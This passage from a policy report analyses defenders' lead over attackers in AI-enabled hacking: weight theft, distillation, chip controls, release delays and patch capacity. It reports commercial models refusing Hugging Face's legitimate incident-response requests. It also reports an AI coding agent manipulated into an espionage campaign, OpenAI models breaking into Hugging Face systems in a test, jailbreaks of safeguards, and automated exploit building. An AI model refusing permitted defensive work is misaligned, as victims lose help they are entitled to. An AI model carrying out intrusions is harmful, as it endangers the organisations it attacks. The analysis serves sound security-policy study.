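In Commey's illustrative settings, defenders deploy after 4.8 months on average and capable attackers find a substitute after 12.6 months, so P is about 0.72 without a scheduled release. AISI's tests found that open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking. If attackers took that long to find a substitute, P would be between 0.45 and 0.59. A release-date lag differs from an attacker's substitution time, but the comparison suggests that 0.72 is optimistic.

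Commey also assumes that the attackers' and defenders' times are independent, but they are probably linked. Sharing the model with more organisations speeds up deployment, but each recipient is another place from which the model can leak. If doubling the number of recipients doubled both rates, P without a scheduled release would stay the same. During the patch gap, a fix on one machine can also help attackers against machines that don't have it yet.

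In the model, an attacker has either an adequate substitute or nothing, and protection is complete on the day it arrives. Real attackers improve by degrees. Commey acknowledges leaving out fixes that don't work, uneven installation and leaks from the selected defenders, and these omissions make P too high. Faulty fixes alone would have a modest effect. In one study that Lbath and colleagues cite, about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not completely remove the flaw. If 7% of deployments failed in this way, the 0.67 in the earlier example would fall to 0.62.

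The calculation also ignores defenders outside the selected group who find their own substitute before the scheduled release, as Hugging Face's engineers did when they turned to GLM-5.2. Where such defenders are quick, more systems are protected by the end of the window than the formula implies. Better estimates would require developers and their partners to record when each defender got access and when each protection was in use. Commey argues that without such records nobody can tell a real head start from early access that never protected anyone.

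## How theft, distillation and chip controls change the lead

An attacker who wants a substitute for a closed model does not have to wait for an open-weight release. Commey lists theft, distillation, access bought through intermediaries, leaked copies and independent development as other routes. A lead-time estimate based only on open-weight releases is therefore likely to be too long, by an amount that depends on how fast these other routes are.

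### Adding the routes together

Each route has its own hazard rate. If the rates are constant and the routes are independent, the combined rate is their sum:

λ = λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …

The attacker's average time to a substitute is one divided by the combined rate. Suppose an open-weight match takes six months on average, close to the six to seven months that Epoch AI measured for hacking in October 2026. Matches then arrive at a rate of 2 a year. If theft would happen once every two years on average, it adds 0.5 a year, which raises the combined rate to 2.5 and cuts the average time to 4.8 months. If theft is as likely as an open-weight match, the combined rate is 4 and the average time is three months.

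| Theft rate per year | Combined rate per year | Average time to a substitute | Chance that theft comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 months | 0% |
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.7 months | 5% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.8 months | 20% |
| 2 | 4 | 3 months | 50% |

The theft rates used here are invented, because nobody has measured the real rate. In the race formula, defenders who need three months on average finish first with probability 0.67 if there is no theft, 0.62 if the theft rate is 0.5 per year, and 0.50 if it is 2 per year.

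Slowing the fastest route helps most. If theft occurs at a rate of 0.5 a year, halving that rate through better security raises the average time from 4.8 to 5.3 months, while halving the rate of open-weight matches raises it to 8 months.

Theft shortens the wait less if the open-weight match comes at exactly six months instead of at a constant rate. A theft rate of 0.5 a year then cuts the average wait only to 5.3 months, and a rate of 2 a year cuts it to 3.8 months.

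Commey's rule also assumes that no event speeds up several routes at once. An open-weight model that is good at hacking, for example, could plausibly help thieves break into the company that is training the next closed model. When routes tend to succeed together, adding their rates underestimates the lead. If an open-weight match and a theft always happened on the same day, after six months on average, the average lead would be six months, but adding the rates would give three.

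Some routes to a substitute have several parts. Stolen weights are useless without the chips to run them, so a thief who gets the weights after two months and the servers after three has a substitute after three months. When steps must happen in sequence, their durations add up.

Adding a separate rate for distillation would count its effect twice. Few attackers would distil a frontier model themselves. More often, a developer does it to improve its own model and then publishes the weights, so distillation mainly makes open-weight releases come sooner. The lags measured in 2026 already include any such speedup.

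### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets all its abilities without having to train it. The defenders' lead over that thief ends as soon as the thief can run the copy. The developer may not notice the theft, because it still has the weights and its service works as before.

The absence of an alarm is only weak reassurance. Suppose the theft rate is 0.5 a year and the developer notices half of all thefts. After six months without an alarm, there is still a 12% chance that somebody has a copy, compared with 22% if the developer did no monitoring.

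A state that steals weights has good reasons to keep them secret, because publishing them would alert the developer and give the same ability to the state's rivals and to criminals. Defenders therefore lose their lead against that state but keep it against everyone else, and a hospital that worries mainly about criminals loses little of its lead. A public leak ends the lead against everyone who can run the model. But defenders can see the leak and know they have to hurry, and defenders whom the developer had excluded can use the leaked copy too. In 2023, Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and somebody posted the weights online about a week later.

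The standard scale for weight security comes from the research organisation RAND. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues defined five security levels by the attackers that a developer should be able to stop:

1. amateurs;
2. professional hackers making opportunistic attempts;
3. criminal syndicates and insiders;
4. the standard operations of leading state hacking agencies;
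5. the top-priority operations of those agencies.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* expected that protection against the most capable states would need much more investment over several years. The security standard that Anthropic adopted for its most capable models in May 2025 aimed to stop criminal groups and corporate spies, but not a state programme that specifically targeted the company. A developer with that standard could still lose its weights to an attacker at the fourth or fifth of RAND's five levels of attacker capability, so planners should not set a state's theft rate to zero.

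Most public allegations about frontier models in 2025 and 2026 concern misuse of a developer's service, not theft of weights. This is only weak evidence that theft is rare, because a successful theft by a state is the kind least likely to become public.

In the best-documented case, the attackers used the closed model itself. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how a group manipulated Anthropic's coding agent into running an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025 and published its own account in November, so the misuse is well established. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

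The attackers in that campaign needed no substitute, so defenders had no lead over them. But Anthropic could see what they did and stop them, which it could not have done if they had run a stolen copy.

In July 2026 OpenAI also disclosed that several of its own models, running with reduced safeguards in a test, had broken into Hugging Face's production systems. As far as the disclosure shows, nobody stole a closed model, but the incident is a reason to think that frontier models could help thieves break into AI companies.

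Estimates of the lead over China vary, and some leave defenders no time. According to *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, which the Washington policy institute CSIS wrote after the release of Mythos Preview, most assessments suggest that China either already has models with comparable hacking abilities or will develop them in slightly less than a year. CSIS does not say how China would have got them.

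### Accusations of distillation

In 2026, American developers and officials made a series of accusations without publishing enough evidence for outsiders to check them. In February, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Anthropic counted more than 24,000 fake accounts and 16 million exchanges, 3.4 million of them by Moonshot. In April, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began sharing information about distillation attempts.

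By September, Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million exchanges, which it attributed to Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and other Chinese developers. That was more than twelve times its count seven months earlier, but the two totals cover different companies, and Anthropic may have become better at detecting suspicious accounts. OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning, and linked part of that attempt to people associated with Moonshot.

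In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. He also alleged that the company had built an internal platform that switched between ways of accessing American models to avoid detection. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* also reported that a pseudonymous commentator had questioned the timing, claiming that Moonshot was already evaluating Kimi K3 internally by April or May, before Fable 5 had been available long enough to be used in developing it.

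Fable 5 came out in June and Kimi K3 on 16 July. That is too little time to train such a large model from scratch, but perhaps enough to use Fable's outputs in post-training, when a developer refines a model's skills. The timing therefore counts against the accusation that most of K3's ability came from Fable, but does not rule out that some of it did.

Moonshot told Chinese media that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to its architecture. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) cites researchers who pointed to the lack of evidence for the US claims, and some of them pointed to the model's technical innovations. The Chinese government had earlier called such claims groundless.

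Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that Kimi K3 introduced itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. This fits the distillation accusation, but text that Claude wrote is all over the internet, so a model trained on that text could do the same even if its developer never deliberately distilled Claude.

Better evidence that distillation matters came from people familiar with the Chinese companies, whom Reuters cited in a report that The Business Times carried in November as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. One said that safeguards against distillation had helped to delay Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5. Another said that Moonshot had slowed down for the same reason and had begun to distil models from Google and Meta instead. The sources were anonymous, but their accounts make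 sense only if the companies had relied to some extent on American models' outputs.

### How much of the lag distillation removes

Nobody has measured how many months theft, distillation or chip controls add to or take off the lead. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether poorer companies could make up a tenfold disadvantage through their own inventions, by copying the leaders' published or leaked ideas, or by distillation. It expects little net advantage from inventions or copying, because the richer companies also have talented researchers and can copy too. It estimates that distillation probably cuts the computing power needed several-fold, but not tenfold.

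The evidence for "several times" is thin, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Distilling DeepSeek-R1 into smaller Qwen2.5 models reduced computing severalfold on the science test GPQA but more than a hundredfold on the mathematics test MATH. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed others of its size across several benchmarks and used six times fewer tokens. Its training combined distillation with other methods, so Epoch AI treats six times as an upper limit on the savings from distillation in that case.

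The amount of data needed is not much of an obstacle to distillation. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

Distillation transfers some skills to smaller models better than others. Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model, after distillation from R1, scored 92.8% on MATH, against 97.3% for R1, but only 49.1% on GPQA, against 71.5%. Distillation is therefore most useful to someone who wants one narrow ability. Reasoning across many kinds of task also needs large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and a company cannot skip that by copying answers.

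Converting a gap in computing power into months requires an assumption about how fast the leaders advance. Suppose the effective computing power behind the best models, counting more chips and better methods, grows tenfold a year. A rival with a tenth of it would be 12 months behind. If distillation makes up a factor of three, the remaining gap is 3.3-fold and the lag is about six months. If it makes up a factor of five, the lag is under four months. These results happen to be close to the lags measured in 2026, but the tenfold growth rate is invented, and slower growth would make every lag longer.

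In an example from Gan's model of a rival that learns from the leader, the rival closes 13% of the gap each month through diffusion, and its lag settles at about six months. If safeguards halved that share while the leader kept its pace, the lag would grow to about eight months after half a year and nine after a full year, and would eventually approach 12. Blocking distillation alone would have a smaller effect, because diffusion also happens through published research and staff who change jobs.

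Distillation may help less with hacking than these figures suggest. The Decoder attributed Kimi K3's weak exploit results to Anthropic's filters, which keep most advanced attacks out of Claude's answers. AISI and CAISI tested the American models without such filters, so they measured abilities that Moonshot could hardly have copied through the public service.

The explanation is plausible but does not fit all the evidence. GLM-5.2 built no complete exploits either, which may only mean that they are hard to build. GLM-5.3 then came close to Mythos Preview on the same benchmark within five months, although Anthropic accuses Z.ai of distillation too and Anthropic's filters were the same kind of obstacle. Z.ai's researchers either got around the filters or developed the skill another way, for instance by reinforcement learning.

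The US government's position has a similar weakness. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 said that models from unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer consistently true, and gave the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as an example.

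Developers can block distillation for a time by not offering the model to the public, since a rival cannot train on outputs it never sees. During the two months when only selected defenders had Mythos Preview, a rival would have had to get its outputs from one of them. Distillation therefore starts later than defenders' access, so a defender-first window is somewhat more valuable than one would estimate by counting months.

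### Whether chip controls lengthen the lag

Distillation helps intermediate models most, while a new flagship needs a large pretraining run, the first and most expensive stage of training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution made this distinction in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Safeguards against distillation should therefore affect the lag sooner, while chip limits should affect it later but more strongly.

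The US government has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but its policy changed direction several times in 2026. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, moved Nvidia's H200 chip from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The conditions included a 25% tariff and a 50% cap on volume, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* adds that buyers that rent out their chips may not pass model weights trained on those chips to undisclosed users without permission. In May, BIS told exporters to keep seeking licences for chips meant for companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies operate (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

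Chinese companies could still rent chips in foreign data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November, aims to stop this by requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies from Macau, or from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. It also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting conditions.

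The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chips' combined speed, which equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that linked data centres count together. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed in practice, 750 of them would need about five months for the 4 × 10²⁴ operations that Epoch AI estimates went into DeepSeek-R1. A company could therefore train a model like R1, which came out in January 2025, within the threshold, but much larger training runs would be impractical without a licence.

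Operators that already provided such services have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. BIS will decide each case separately, so the effect on the lag will depend on how many licences it grants.

The strongest evidence that the rule will lengthen the lag comes from the companies it targets. Moonshot has released a major model every six months since July 2025. According to a person with knowledge of its operations, it expects a release to take 12 months or longer if it loses all overseas computing, which would delay Kimi K4 until about the middle of 2027. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but the rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Before the rule, Tang Jie, a founder of Z.ai, had suggested that the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening.

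Longer intervals between releases increase a developer's average lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier at release as the last. Suppose a developer's model is four months behind at release and falls a further month behind every month until the next one. It is seven months behind on average if releases are six months apart, and ten if they are 12 months apart. Other open-weight developers release models in between, so the lag of the best open-weight model would grow by less than three months unless the rule slowed them all. Paul Triolo, a consultant whom VOA interviewed, thinks Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers do.

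The lag has shrunk despite years of chip controls, which is evidence against expecting the new rule to lengthen it. In AISI's hacking tests, open-weight models were six to ten months behind in 2025 and four to seven months behind in 2026. But the lag might have shrunk even faster without the controls, and the companies could rent chips abroad for that whole period, so this record is a poor guide to the new rule's effect.

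Chinese developers also have other ways to make progress. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in the same week as the reports of delay. It built GLM-5.4 on an existing model with 750 billion parameters and claims that the new model matches others three to four times larger. Z.ai and DeepSeek are working with Huawei to train on its Ascend chips, and Moonshot is looking for computing power in Europe. Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs. Chan expects the gap to widen at first and Chinese developers to become less vulnerable to controls later.

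Smuggling also weakens the controls. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, but he published no proof. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reported that in November the Commerce Department put the Singapore company Megaspeed and six other firms on its Entity List, citing the risk that chips could reach unauthorised users. Such a listing does not prove that chips were diverted.

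This evidence makes a longer lag in 2027 more likely than not, perhaps by a few months, but none of it measures the November rule's effect. Controls also do nothing about models that are already public. For example, a criminal group running Kimi K3 on eight chips is far below the threshold.

Export controls on models can cut off defenders' access. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to apply for licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Companies and governments in allied countries lost the models without warning, while any attacker with a substitute could keep using it. The US government had also planned to control exports of some model weights under the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, but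 it never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

Chip controls and safeguards against distillation slow a rival's development, but they don't stop theft. Suppose they lengthen the average wait for an open-weight match from six to nine months. With a theft rate of 0.5 a year, the attacker's average wait grows from 4.8 to 6.5 months, a gain of 1.7 months rather than three. With a theft rate of 2 a year, the gain is about 0.6 months. In Commey's model, attackers put more effort into getting a substitute when access is worth more to them. If the longer wait led a state to try harder and doubled its theft rate from 0.5 to 1 a year, its average wait would be 5.1 months, only 0.3 months longer than before the controls.

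## How release decisions set the length of the lead

Theft, distillation and chip controls affect how soon a second developer gets a model about as good as the first's. That developer then decides whether to publish the weights. If it does, defenders lose their lead that day against every attacker who can run the model. If it doesn't, attackers have to get past the safeguards on its service or find another way to get the capability.

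Each developer controls only its own releases, so waiting a year before publishing a model gives defenders a year only if nobody else publishes an adequate substitute first.

### How long developers have waited

Some developers publish a model's weights on the day they announce it, as Meta did with Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek did with R1. Commey contrasts these with two models whose weights came later. OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early text generator, in February 2019. It published smaller versions first and the largest one 264 days after the announcement. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to customers on 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later.

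Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, citing security. When it launched the model on 14 August 2026, it said the weights would be public "soon in two weeks" (quoted in SemiAnalysis, 2026). According to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026), Z.ai kept that promise and said it had spent the time on safety evaluations and hardening.

Two weeks is too short for most repairs. If a fix takes three months on average to reach users, at a constant rate, and no attacker finds a substitute in the meantime, the chance that the fix is in place is 11% after 11 days, 14% after two weeks and 94% after 264 days. The 94% figure, for GPT-2's delay, is useful only for comparing the lengths of the delays, because the main worry about GPT-2 was fake text, which nobody can patch.

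Z.ai reported 2,436 vulnerabilities from its own search, but only 53 were public when GLM-5.3 launched, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. The company kept the rest confidential while it notified the affected projects. Their maintainers had two weeks, plus any notice Z.ai had already given them, before anyone could run the same model on their code without supervision.

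The value of a delay also depends on who can use the model in the meantime. Axios reported that Z.ai gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. But ordinary customers could already use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's service, so the partners had a head start only on work that the service's safeguards would have blocked. Moonshot gave everyone access to Kimi K3 on the same day, so its 11-day delay gave defenders no head start over other customers, although Moonshot could still watch for misuse.

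Z.ai also weakened its own delay. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that the company had published the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller 320-billion-parameter version, while still holding back the main model. GLM-5.3-Flash built a working Chrome exploit for $20.40 in Anthropic's tests.

A short delay is still useful for testing, because the developer can cancel the release until the delay ends. Z.ai could also use the time to make the model refuse more harmful requests, which may stop casual users. However, Anthropic's testers later got past the safeguards with simple techniques, and Z.ai acknowledged that it cannot control how people modify the published model. The licence requires some large hosting companies to pass a Z.ai security review, but a criminal who downloads the weights has no reason to ask for one.

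The delay was short partly because Z.ai had not foreseen the problem. It had deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, but according to the model card, *GLM-5.3*, hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as the company expanded post-training. On ExploitGym, a test of exploit building, GLM-5.3 solved 130 of 869 tasks in six hours, while GLM-5.2, which uses the same base model, solved 39. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so another company with enough chips and training tasks might have made a similar improvement on its own. Publishing a model can therefore shorten the lead on abilities the model doesn't yet have.

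### Whom restriction delays

Commey compares four policies that a developer could adopt for a dangerous model:

- controlled access, in which the developer keeps the weights and decides who may use the model;
- a defender-first window, followed by publication with safeguards;
- immediate publication with safeguards;
- immediate publication with minimal restrictions.

Release decisions affect three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as states and organised criminals, can look for a substitute while the model is private. Opportunistic attackers act only if a capable model is easy to get. Ordinary defenders are spread over many organisations, and most of them are not selected partners.

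When a developer restricts access to a model, sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders both have to find substitutes. In Commey's illustrative settings, this takes the attackers 12.6 months on average and the defenders 17.1, so the attackers typically have the ability 4.5 months sooner. Restriction leaves sophisticated attackers better equipped than ordinary defenders whenever the attackers find substitutes faster. A state agency, for example, can steal weights or buy access through intermediaries, which a hospital will not do.

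Publication most helps the groups that would otherwise have waited longest for a capability. If a group finds substitutes at a constant rate λ, the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). Immediate publication raises its chance of having the capability at that date by the same amount. At Commey's rates, the increase after one year is 39 percentage points for sophisticated attackers and 50 for ordinary defenders.

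This result reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than attackers do. In one of Commey's examples, attackers take five years on average to find a substitute and defenders take eight months, and after a year publication adds 3.7 times as much to attackers' abilities as to defenders'. The result can also reverse when the model is much more useful for attack than for defence, even if attackers find substitutes faster.

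### When restriction is still better

Comparing sophisticated attackers with ordinary defenders leaves out opportunistic attackers, who have almost no way to get the model unless the developer publishes it. Publication raises their chance of having it by nearly 100 percentage points. If there are many of them, they can do more harm than the defenders who gain access prevent.

Publication is also irreversible, whereas a developer that keeps a model private can publish it later if restriction turns out to be a mistake. Commey therefore adds a one-time penalty to the open policies for losses that persist because nobody can recall the weights.

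Extra defenders add protection only if they use the model. Commey tested a case in which attackers and defenders both need time after publication to make the model work for them. Immediate publication with safeguards beat a defender-first window only when defenders needed less time than sophisticated attackers.

A simplified version of the model shows how these effects combine. Restriction delays sophisticated attackers and so avoids part of the harm they would have done with the model from the first day. If future harm counts for less at a rate of ρ a year, the share avoided is

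ρ/(λ + ρ)

Immediate publication is better only if its other effects outweigh this share of the harm. Those effects are the protection that additional defenders provide and benefits such as privacy and competition, minus opportunistic misuse and the disadvantage of being unable to undo publication. If their total is negative, restriction is better no matter how quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes.

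Commey sets the discount rate ρ at 0.35. If sophisticated attackers take 12.6 months on average to gain the capability, restriction avoids 27% of the harm. If they take six months, closer to the lags measured for hacking in 2026, it avoids 15%, and if they take three, 8%. Lowering ρ to 0.05 cuts the six-month figure to about 2%, because harm in later years then counts almost as much as harm now.

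If a state already has a substitute, restriction doesn't reduce the harm that state can do. The case for restriction then depends only on other attackers and on irreversibility.

### How the four policies rank

Commey's full model scores each policy as its benefits minus its harm, in arbitrary units. The table shows these scores at the baseline settings and how often each policy came out best when Commey varied 13 inputs across 2,048 settings.

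| Policy | Baseline score | Best in this share of settings | Does well when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% | Opportunistic misuse is fairly high but broad defensive use is valuable |
| Immediate publication with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% | Opportunistic misuse is moderate |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | Opportunistic misuse is severe and substitutes are slow to arrive |
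| Immediate publication with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% | Opportunistic misuse is very low |

The shares show how much of the range that Commey chose favours each policy. They are not probabilities, because nobody knows which settings are realistic. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of settings when Commey narrowed the ranges and in 32.3% when they were wider, almost level with safeguarded publication at 33.4%.

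The results also depend on Commey's assumption that more open policies bring larger benefits unrelated to security, such as privacy, competition and freedom from dependence on one supplier. Controlled access was best in 31.5% of settings when the difference in benefits was smallest, and in 6.5% when it was largest. Someone who cares only about hacking would therefore rank the open policies lower than they rank in the table.

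At the baseline settings, the best window lasts 1.72 years, far longer than any delay that Moonshot or Z.ai allowed. Commey warns against reading this as a recommendation, because the calculation capped the window at two years and the result is close to that limit. Defenders would also need other developers to hold back similar models for as long.

Commey advises tying publication to results, such as tested patches and help for organisations that could not otherwise install them, and reviewing the decision when new foreign weights appear. A fixed date like Z.ai's doesn't depend on whether anyone has fixed the vulnerabilities.

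### The dispute after the Hugging Face intrusion

Ee and Kraprayoon think restricted access provides valuable time, but they say it also delays beneficial uses, creates a gap between organisations with access and those without, and makes a developer's claims about its model hard to check. They warn that time alone achieves little. China's zero-Covid policy kept the virus out for about two years, but many elderly people were still poorly protected when the policy ended.

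The opposing view is that restricting models deprives defenders of tools they need. The best evidence for this is that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 in July 2026, after commercial models had refused to process its evidence of the intrusion. The company used GLM-5.2 to extract traces of the attack and identify the affected credentials from more than 17,000 recorded events. Running the model on its own machines also kept the evidence away from outside companies.

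Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that systems able to stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. He says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

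In SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not finish the benchmark. A model that never refuses is equally convenient for incident responders and intruders.

The Hugging Face case is better evidence against badly designed safeguards than for publishing dangerous models. The commercial models were already on sale, but they could not distinguish a victim's requests from an attacker's. Commey suggests that developers could offer identified responders an emergency mode, with logging and later review, or that an operator could keep a vetted, publicly unreleased model on its own servers. Hugging Face recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models and having a self-hosted model ready as a fallback. But the fallback it used was available only because Z.ai had published the weights.

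Hugging Face was also an unusually capable defender. It had the staff and hardware to run a model with about 750 billion parameters during an emergency, which few hospitals could do. A hospital benefits from a published model only after somebody turns it into a working product or fix, so Papadatos's point about speed is convincing for hospitals and similar organisations. It is less convincing for software companies and security firms, which can start work the day a model is published.

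Closed models offer imperfect protection too. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The developer of a closed model can fix such a weakness for all its users at once, which nobody can do for downloaded copies.

Developers of open and closed models each profit from the release policy they defend. Three days after GLM-5.3's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells access to closed models, and Commey notes that this revenue gives a company a reason to restrict a model even if the restriction protects nobody. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as an "open shield" for defenders, but a developer that publishes its model's weights can win users while other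 people are harmed by misuse.

### Falling costs and the limits of enforcement

Refusing to publish protects a capability only as long as few others can reproduce it. Tobias Sytsma of RAND models this problem in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (2026), which considers governments trying to keep a capability from untrustworthy actors. In the model, each actor compares the value of the capability with the cost of getting it. As the cost falls, more actors find it worthwhile, and the government has to stop or watch more of them. Even if policy doesn't change, control can fail once this work exceeds what the government can sustain.

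Suppose, for illustration, that only one actor would pay $1 billion for a capability, and that the number willing to pay doubles each time the cost halves. If the cost starts at $1 billion and falls fivefold every year, five actors are willing to pay after one year, 25 after two and 125 after three. A government that can watch 50 actors can no longer watch them all after about two years and five months. An export control that doubles the cost delays this by about five months, and so does doubling the number of actors the government can watch.

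Sytsma recommends extending the window by using enforcement whose cost grows slowly as the number of actors rises. If the cost in the example grew only with the square root of that number, the same budget would cover 2,500 actors and last twice as long. Rules for a few cloud companies might work this way, because inspectors would not have to monitor every customer.

Publishing a model shortens the process because anyone who downloads it doesn't have to pay for its training. If running the model and hiring people to use it costs $1 million, publication in the example would put the capability within reach of 1,000 actors at once, while falling costs alone would take more than four years to do so.

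Sytsma wants governments to use the lead time to strengthen defences and control the other things an attacker needs to cause harm with a model, because some of those may stay scarce after the model has spread. This advice is more useful where attackers need physical materials than in hacking, where they need little beyond a computer and a target. Sytsma does not consider failure inevitable, because it requires three conditions at once and policy can influence two of them.

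### Government rules on publishing weights

US policy has mostly encouraged open-weight models. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported them, and an executive order of 2 June 2026 created only voluntary government testing of advanced models, with a 30-day period before release. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) quotes a clause in the order saying that nothing in its section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for publishing models. The administration had briefly considered licensing the most powerful models, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

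*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the testing framework that followed in August exempts open-weight models from US companies and that the White House had no plans to publish it. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that on 4 August officials told AI companies they were considering whether to include open-weight models.

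The framework does not restrict Chinese models either. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes other measures the administration has considered. One would have let US companies host Chinese models only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Another was to put Chinese developers on the Entity List. Such rules could make Chinese models harder for American businesses to use, but attackers would keep the copies they already have.

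China's rules concern public services more than weights. The Interim Measures, in force since 15 August 2023, set content, data and privacy rules for companies that offer generative AI to the public. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment. The measures do not cover research or internal use, and they give the government no way to recall copies of weights abroad. In its 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan, the government called for cross-border open-source communities, so it is promoting the kind of release that shortens defenders' lead.

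US law may limit any licensing system. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether the Constitution treats weights as speech, and he recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system in case it does.

Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes protecting AI companies from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security and on preventing distillation. In return, the companies would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. Defenders would then know well in advance when to expect each release, whereas GLM-5.3 came with only two weeks' notice. The schedule would bind only the companies that accepted the bargain, so a Chinese developer could still end the lead earlier.

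## How much software can be repaired in the time available

Release decisions, theft and chip controls affect how many months of lead defenders get. How much they can repair in that time depends on how quickly a flaw moves through six stages. Someone finds the flaw, confirms that it is real and reports it to the people who maintain the software. The maintainers then write a fix and release it, and users install it. In 2026 AI cut the time to find and confirm flaws to hours or days, but it had much less effect on the later stages. As a result, defenders found far more flaws than they repaired.

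### Finding and confirming flaws

OpenAI has published some of the most detailed timings. In mid-October 2026 it used the model that became GPT-6 Cyber to search the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs Android phones, cloud servers and supercomputers. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), AI agents first picked out the 7% of the code that matters for security and that ordinary users can reach. Within 12 hours, other agents had listed 2,308 possible flaws in that code. Another group tried to trigger each flaw on isolated test machines and reproduced 1,724, or 75%, in 30 hours.

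The agents then built working exploits for 948 distinct flaws. Each exploit lets someone who already has an ordinary account on a computer take full control of it, so an outside attacker would first need another way in. The run cost $1.2 million, or $1,279 per exploit. Hacking contests have paid $20,000 and $70,000 for single exploits of this kind.

Hardening the kernel raised the cost per exploit only a little. OpenAI also ran its system on a kernel adapted from a Google contest. This kernel has extra protections and exposes less code to users. The system built 21 exploits in 112 hours for $32,936, or about $1,570 each. That is 23% more than on the ordinary kernel, although the two runs were very different in size.

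Until recently, AI-generated bug reports took maintainers more time to confirm than they were worth. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that anyone could easily prompt a model to "find" a problem, while maintainers had to spend hours showing that a plausible report was wrong. The solution combined better models with software that makes the model write and run a test for each suspected flaw and discard the ones it cannot reproduce.

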